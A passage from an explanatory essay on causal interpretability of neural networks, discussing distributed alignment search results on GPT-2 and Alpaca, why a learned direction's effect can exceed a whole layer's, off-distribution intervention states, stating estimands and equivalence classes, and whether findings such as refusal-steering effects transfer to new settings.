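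The GPT-2 results matter more. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They report interchange accuracy of about 85 per cent in Alpaca, a much larger model to which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied an extended form of DAS. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components may contribute to the same task, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

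Another possible explanation for the whole layer's low effect is that the layer contains two active parts that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to happen in many layers. But it isn't far-fetched, since Ahmad and colleagues found components that oppose each other in intact models.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why searches find such directions so easily. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. If the sum held exactly in the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP layer would have an effect of −8 − 46.7 = −54.7 per cent. The usual DAS training goal keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours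 such directions.

In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, replacing a movie review with one of the opposite sentiment shifts a small Qwen model's log-odds between "terrible" and "great". Copying the entire last state before the output has exactly the same effect, because everything passes through that state. Copying only one learned direction of it shifts the log-odds three times as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They found this across 14 models. Inside the networks, copying directions learned by ordinary DAS also had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

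One recommended check is to report the effect of copying the whole state alongside any learned effect. This takes little compute, but it can't distinguish a dormant pathway from two active parts that cancel out.

### States that no input produces

In the three-neuron network, every input gives h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = 0, so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in normal use. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) as showing that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. An experiment that does this may show how the network reacts to an unusual state rather than how it normally works.

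But the right experiment, copying only the third neuron, gives (1, 0, 5), and no input produces that state either. This abnormal state does no harm because the output ignores the first neuron. Researchers often intervene to separate two quantities that always vary together, and any experiment that does this has to create an abnormal state. Such a state is therefore a reason for further checks, not proof that the result is wrong. For example, researchers can test whether a smaller edit has a proportionally smaller effect, or whether the abnormal part of the state affects later layers.

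### Stating what an experiment identifies

In these disputes, people often agree on the result of editing a network but disagree about what it means. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand (the quantity they want to estimate), the intervention class (the kinds of edit the experiment uses) and the equivalence class (the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart). They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

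For the network that adds three numbers, the estimand could be the interchange accuracy for S over all pairs of inputs, and the intervention class could be swaps of everything at L. The equivalence class then includes both "the network has added x and y" and "the network holds x and y side by side". Allowing swaps of parts of L can distinguish the two explanations.

The same discipline applies to their refusal example, which illustrated Pearl's three levels:

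| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the model uses that information |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here affect refusal on the prompts tested | Whether there are other routes, and whether the edit works against new attacks |
| On one prompt, replacing them turns a harmful answer into a refusal | This edit would have made the model refuse this prompt | Whether it works on any other prompt |

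No row of the table justifies a phrase such as "the refusal mechanism". For example, if a model has two routes to refusal and either is enough, activating one makes the model refuse, but the model still refuses when only that route is deleted.

A researcher can test whether a component is necessary on one prompt by deleting it and rerunning the prompt, as long as she states whether she let other components compensate. Ruling out every other route through the network is much harder.

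### Will the finding hold elsewhere?

A finding carries over to new conditions only if whatever the effect depends on stays the same, or if researchers can correct for the difference. Causal researchers call this transport. Suppose that steering a model's activations raises refusal by 40 percentage points on openly harmful requests and by 5 points on requests disguised as fiction. (These numbers are invented.) A test set with 90 per cent open requests gives an average effect of 36.5 points. If only 30 per cent of real requests are open, the effect is

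0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 points.

This correction assumes that the effect on each kind of request is the same in both settings and that the test covered every kind, so it cannot account for attacks that nobody has thought of.

If a network's weights stay the same, so do its functions, and only the activations they receive change. A new version of the model has different functions, so a direction found in the old version may represent something else in the new one. In a model with a different design, the direction may not exist. The hypothesised algorithm can still apply, but researchers have to search again for where the new model implements it. Even with unchanged weights, findings often fail to transfer to new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite edited facts that revert when someone rewords the question, and classifiers that stop working when the data changes.

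Some researchers doubt that identifying a unique mechanism is worth the effort. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability research should choose measurable tasks connected to an ultimate goal and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Méloux and colleagues also allow that incompatible explanations may be acceptable if each helps to predict or control the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if explanations that would fail at the ultimate goal would also fail at the task.

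The pragmatic view is right where the real conditions can be tested directly. For example, Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions. An employer could use it without knowing whether the directions they found are how the model represents race, as long as somebody repeats the test for new kinds of job and new versions of the model. The case for identification is stronger for rare failures and deliberate attacks, which no test set fully covers. A guarantee about these still depends on assumptions about the network, but Joshi and colleagues' proposal at least requires researchers to state those assumptions so that others can check them.
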